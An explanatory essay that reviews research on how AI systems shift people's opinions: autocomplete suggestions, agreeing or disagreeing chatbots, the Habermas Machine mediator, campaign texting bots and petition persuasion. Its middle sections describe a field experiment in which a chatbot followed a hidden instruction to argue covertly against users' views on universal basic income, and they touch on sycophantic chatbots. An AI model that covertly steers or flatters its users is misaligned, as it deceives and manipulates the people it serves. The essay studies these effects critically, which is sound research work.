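When AI suggestions shift writers' opinions, the writers may be adjusting their views to fit what they wrote, inferring their views from it, or finding one side's arguments fresher in mind. Bhat and Naaman (2026) note in *Reactive Writers* that researchers still know little about the changes in the writing process that lead to this shift. Warning participants about the bias did not help, and about three quarters of them found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

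These assistants were far more one-sided than ordinary ones. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested argued for the chosen side. The experiments therefore show that suggestions can change writers' opinions, but not how much an ordinary assistant changes them. They also measured only short-term effects. Still, even a small effect on writers would matter in the network model. If everyone's starting opinion in the worked example also rose by 0.05, the average would settle at 0.56 instead of 0.53.

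### Talking to a person after talking to a chatbot

A chatbot may even influence conversations it takes no part in. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps the environment, first with a chatbot and then with a person. The chatbot always agreed with them, always disagreed, or presented both sides. The person was a member of the research team who followed a script, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards consensus.

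| Chatbot | Changed position after the chatbot | Expressed agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Always agreed | 33% | 49% of exchanges |
| Both sides | 31% | 39% |
| Always disagreed | 59% | 31% |

Song and colleagues conclude that the disagreeing chatbot made people more open to changing their minds, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The disagreeing chatbot's effect differed detectably only from the balanced chatbot's, and each group had fewer than 30 people. For agreement with the person, only the gap between 49% and 31% was significant. The analysis also treated 502 exchanges as independent although they came from 83 people, so it overstates the certainty of this result.

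If the carry-over is real, people may have copied the chatbot's agreeable manner, or those who had just spent several minutes answering objections may have been readier to answer more. If the agreement was sincere, a sycophantic chatbot would make its users easier for the next person to influence, whereas polite agreement would affect only the tone of the conversation. The reported opinion changes don't show whether the agreement was sincere, because they compare opinions before and after the chatbot and don't cover the conversation with the person.

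### AI mediators and common ground

AI can also rewrite opinions in order to help people agree. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that takes its name from the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements.
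3. A reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a revised one.

In experiments by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often converged afterwards. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to this success. The first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to how many people held them, while the revised statements gave minority views extra weight.

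Averaging models don't obviously predict that a mediator helps. If an AI makes two opponents' views sound more moderate to each other, each hears an opinion closer to their own and moves less. The two people from the first section, who start at 0.2 and 0.8, settle at 0.4 and 0.6 when they talk directly. An editor with $m = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.5$ would leave them slightly further apart, at 0.38 and 0.62.

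Bounded-confidence models can explain the benefit. With a limit of 0.5, these two would ignore each other, but both would consider a common statement at 0.5 and move to 0.35 and 0.65.

People who agree on a text may still disagree on the issue, and may not get on any better. A critique in Communications of the ACM points out that the experiments didn't measure participants' attitudes towards each other, so the machine may have found only a compromise in wording. MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg add that people may trust the machine because they wrongly see its design choices as objective. For instance, the voting rule determines how much a minority counts.

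AI that joins a live discussion has been less successful at changing the outcome. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) describes an experiment in which 281 groups had to pool their members' knowledge to choose the best city for a sporting event. An LLM facilitator got the groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

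In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations between charities. LLM facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, although participants preferred it to discussing without a facilitator. The facilitator may have had little to add, because the groups had only five minutes and already had an incentive to agree, since agreement gave their choices more weight in the final payout. The Habermas Machine had a more favourable task, since it could write many statements and select the one people were most likely to endorse.

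The facilitators nevertheless shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This is the largest of several shifts found in an exploratory analysis, so it probably overstates the usual effect. Participants said they preferred LLM facilitators mainly because they felt more included, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal than before. A group's satisfaction with its mediator is therefore a poor test of whether the mediator influenced the decision.

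## From experiments to everyday use

Nearly everyone in the experiments so far had agreed to pay attention, usually for money. Outside a study, people can ignore a message, change the subject or close the window. Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2026 to find out how much influence a chatbot has when its users decide what to talk about.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 joined a chatbot platform built to work like ChatGPT or Claude. Participants first used it for about four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

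- The control group (1,106 people) used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- The covert group (1,422) used the same chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions.
- The overt group (632) used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view on UBI.

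The hidden instruction was for the chatbot to mention UBI as one policy idea when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, and to add one or two sentences for or against it. The chatbot could do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose. A second model checked the additions and removed closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday topics.

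Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), or about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. One overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. The effect of covert persuasion was not detectable in any of the seven weekly surveys and showed no sign of growing.

### Why the covert effect was so small

Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely UBI came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's 92,308 conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily digest, along with suggested conversation topics about the economy. These additions raised the share to 60% by the end.

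Most political topics would have offered fewer opportunities for influence. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Participants averaged about 64 conversations in eight weeks, so only about one person in 40 would have discussed abortion.

Rarity explains less than half of the gap, however. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was

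$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

standard deviations. Missed exposure therefore halved the effect, but people who did hear the argument still moved only about a fifth as far as those in the overt conversation. The weakness of the message mattered more than its rarity.

One reason is that the covert conversations said less about UBI, with a median of 54 words each compared with 212 in the overt one. Arguments against UBI also tended to acknowledge its benefits first. The effect probably also faded, since people might have read a mention weeks before the final survey. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the last 24 hours, although these people may differ from the rest in other ways. Hearing the argument more often didn't clearly increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had offered the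 most openings heard it 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.8 times for the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

Covert persuasion can evidently have a moderate effect once people are discussing the topic at length, so secrecy itself was not the obstacle. In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. A hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and no effect was detectable after nine weeks.

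### The price of being noticed

A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and that it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations each. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. Their use did not fall detectably, but they were paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so use was a poor test of whether they would have left without the payment.

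Training for user approval may also discourage open persuasion. Velez and colleagues took opening messages from 437 covert conversations and generated new replies under the overt instruction. A reward model scored these 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert replies. The gap came from the overt replies that brought up UBI.

The experiment covered only one policy and one hidden instruction, which leaves other methods untested. A company could train a model to be persuasive or have it draw on biased sources. It could also have the model slant its answers slightly on hundreds of issues at once, though outside auditors would then have more chances to spot the pattern. Because the first effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

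The comparison also can't detect any influence that the ordinary chatbot had on everyone, because all three groups used the platform for the same eight weeks. Subtracting one group's results from another's shows only the effect of the hidden instruction.

### Multiplying the steps

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has concentrated too much on how persuasive a message is per person and too little on how many people encounter it. Splitting exposure into two steps and allowing for fading gives

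$$\text{total influence} = \text{reach} \times \text{engagement} \times \text{effect} \times \text{persistence}$$

Reach is the share of the target population that receives a message. Engagement is the share of recipients who read or answer it, and effect is the average shift among those who engage. Persistence is the share of that shift that remains when it matters, for example on election day. Multiplying these four numbers gives the average remaining shift across the whole target population.

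Campaign texting is a good test case. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots loaded with approved material to text voters. The bots could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one even though he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI".

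The most widely applicable number is the reply rate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts it at 1.7% for one campaign, citing the CBS News report of 30 October 2026. The figure is therefore the campaign's own account of its results, not an experimental finding. A second case suggests that it is typical. Before a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters in support of the candidate Chris Taylor, and just over 10,000 of them, about 1%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

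If every targeted voter receives the text, 1.7% reply and each of those moves by 10 points, the average shift is

$$1 \times 0.017 \times 10 = 0.17 \text{ points}$$

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month, which would leave 0.07 points. The table compares this with other cases, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Case | Share who engage | Shift among them | Average shift | After a month, if 40% remains |
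|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid conversation about a policy | 100% | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Campaign texts about a policy | 1.7% | 10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Campaign texts about a candidate | 1.7% | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Covert mentions of UBI | 51% | 2.4 | 1.2 | Not measured |

The covert chatbot had a quarter of the assumed effect on each person who engaged, but its average effect was seven times that of the texts. Its advantage was that people were already using it, though much of this was due to the study, which paid them to keep talking and steered them towards economic topics.

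Ten points is probably too high an estimate for the texts, because it comes from conversations that lasted several minutes, whereas a reply to a campaign may be a single word. Tadepalli reports that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. If those people moved by 10 points and no one else moved, the average shift would be between 0.02 and 0.03 points. People who answer a campaign's texts may also be unusually interested in politics and already sure of their vote.

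### What a persuaded voter costs

Low engagement matters less if messages are cheap enough. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot and by standard campaign methods, accounting for whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. Its estimates, as reported in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), were $48–75 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods. Chatbots were cheaper, but by much less than the near-zero cost of generating text might suggest.

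The reason is that campaigns must pay to reach everyone, including those who ignore them. If contacting one person costs $c$, a share $g$ engages and a share $q$ of those changes their vote, then

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{c}{g\,q}$$

If a text costs 3 cents, 1.7% of people reply and one in 20 conversations wins a vote, each vote costs about $35. If the reply rate halves, the cost doubles to about $70. A more persuasive model lowers the cost because more conversations win a vote, but a cheaper model hardly changes it.

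In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive. But the comparison holds only for people who take part in the conversation, while an advertisement can reach people who would never answer a text.

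### Is attention the bottleneck?

Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder. Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI's success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. People in studies volunteer for long conversations and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source, whereas a campaign must first get people to listen.

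Tadepalli's stronger evidence is the low reply rates and OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024, which both bear directly on attention. Some of the operations in the report had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, and none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. But this evidence comes from much weaker models, and the scale measures spread, not whether the few people who saw the posts changed their minds.

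The election results are less informative. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. Polls then underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that successful AI persuasion would have produced a late swing towards Republicans. However, AI-generated advertisements have none of the features that make conversations persuasive. Polling errors of several points would also hide a 0.17-point shift towards either party.

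Attention is no longer scarce when voters start the conversation themselves. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics each week. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the research, and such firms have an interest in convincing campaigns that chatbots matter. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues suggest that these questions are a small share of chatbot use. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. A broader category of politics, public policy and social issues accounted for 5.75%.

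A small average effect can still matter. A shift of a fraction of a point could change the result of a close election, and people who do change their minds may influence others. But campaigns on both sides can buy the same technology, and their efforts would then partly cancel out.

### Signing is different from agreeing

The "effect" in the formula depends on what a persuader wants. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants could give up at any point, and to sign they had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

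The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, they raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first study also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced most signatures:

| Second study | Increase in signing | Effect on support for the petition |
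|---|---|---|
| Information about the issue | 16.2 points, the lowest of eight strategies | Among the highest |
| Concrete plans for when and how to act | 21.2 points | Not among the reasons it did well |
| All strategies combined | 23.7 points | Not needed for its lead in signing |

Across all conditions, the effect on support for a petition hardly predicted the effect on signing it, with correlations of 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second. Conditions in which people said they learned more changed opinions more but did not produce more signatures.

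These near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The first study had 15 conditions with about 430 people in each, so each estimate of the share of people who signed had a margin of error of up to about 5 percentage points. Errors that large can hide a real relationship. The difference between information and the other strategies is better supported, because it appeared in a second study designed to test it.

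Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. Supporters already agree, but they may need someone to get them to act. Since all eight strategies worked, part of the effect may simply come from spending seven minutes on the petition. A comparison with a group that received only a reminder would have tested this.

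For campaign texts, this suggests that mobilising supporters is a more realistic aim than converting opponents. Supporters are probably also more likely to reply. But if only 1.7% of people reply, a 19.7 percentage point increase in signing among them would raise signing across everyone targeted by only about 0.33 points.

### Advice that nobody meant as persuasion

The argument that attention is the bottleneck applies to persuaders who have to find an audience. A chatbot that someone consults every day about work, health or relationships already has one. Its ordinary answers may have only a small effect, but close to 100% of the people who ask a question receive the answer and engage with it. If an answer moved each of them by 1 point, its average effect would be about six times that of the campaign texts.

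In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in LLMs' answers to requests for information or advice. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts making such requests into opening questions and simulated 6,000 conversations with five LLMs, some with an instruction to persuade and others without. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, then labelled the techniques in the replies. Without the instruction, 7,654 of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same posts.

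The figure is less alarming than it sounds because the most common technique was a logical appeal, which appeared in 68.9% of the LLMs' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. By this standard, almost any advice that comes with a reason counts as persuasive. The audit also used simulated users and did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

People's persuasion techniques relied more on negative emotions and personal experience, while LLMs more often gave reasons and framed the issue in a particular way. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the LLMs' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall. So even without being asked to persuade, the chatbots gave the kind of reasoned answers that change attitudes in experiments, and they added emotional support where users were most likely to be vulnerable.

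Companionship could make this influence stronger, but the evidence is weak. In the UBI experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants also did paid tasks for only four weeks, which is a poor test of how confiding in the same chatbot for a year would affect someone.

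### When use continues

Repeated influence can build up only if some of it lasts until the next conversation. Suppose that a chatbot pushes an opinion by 1 point each month and that 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the following month. The total then approaches

$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

and stops growing. If 14% of each push instead became permanent, which is the share that remained ten months after the conversations with AI persuaders, the lasting part would reach 1.7 points after a year and continue to rise. The two assumptions give similar results at first but very different ones after ten years. The UBI experiment can't distinguish them, because its participants heard too few arguments for much to accumulate.

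Studies lasting more than one session suggest that users' habits may change as well as their opinions. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which 992 people asked LLMs for advice every day for five days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations or had survey information about the user. People with a personalised model sought advice and shared information differently from people with an ordinary one. Such changes could matter for persuasion, since someone who consults a chatbot more often gives it more opportunities to influence them. The experiment was too short to show whether the changes last.

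*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. A chatbot with web search discussed the items with them and tried to correct their mistakes. Their accuracy improved by 21% while they had this help. But when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start.

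A persuasion study on a single issue would have recorded only the improvement. The decline suggests that people came to rely on the chatbot instead of learning to judge the news themselves, which would leave them more dependent on its accuracy. But all 67 participants used the chatbot, and the items differed between phases, so fatigue or harder items could also explain the decline. A comparison group that judged the same items for a month without AI would show how much of the decline came from relying on the chatbot.
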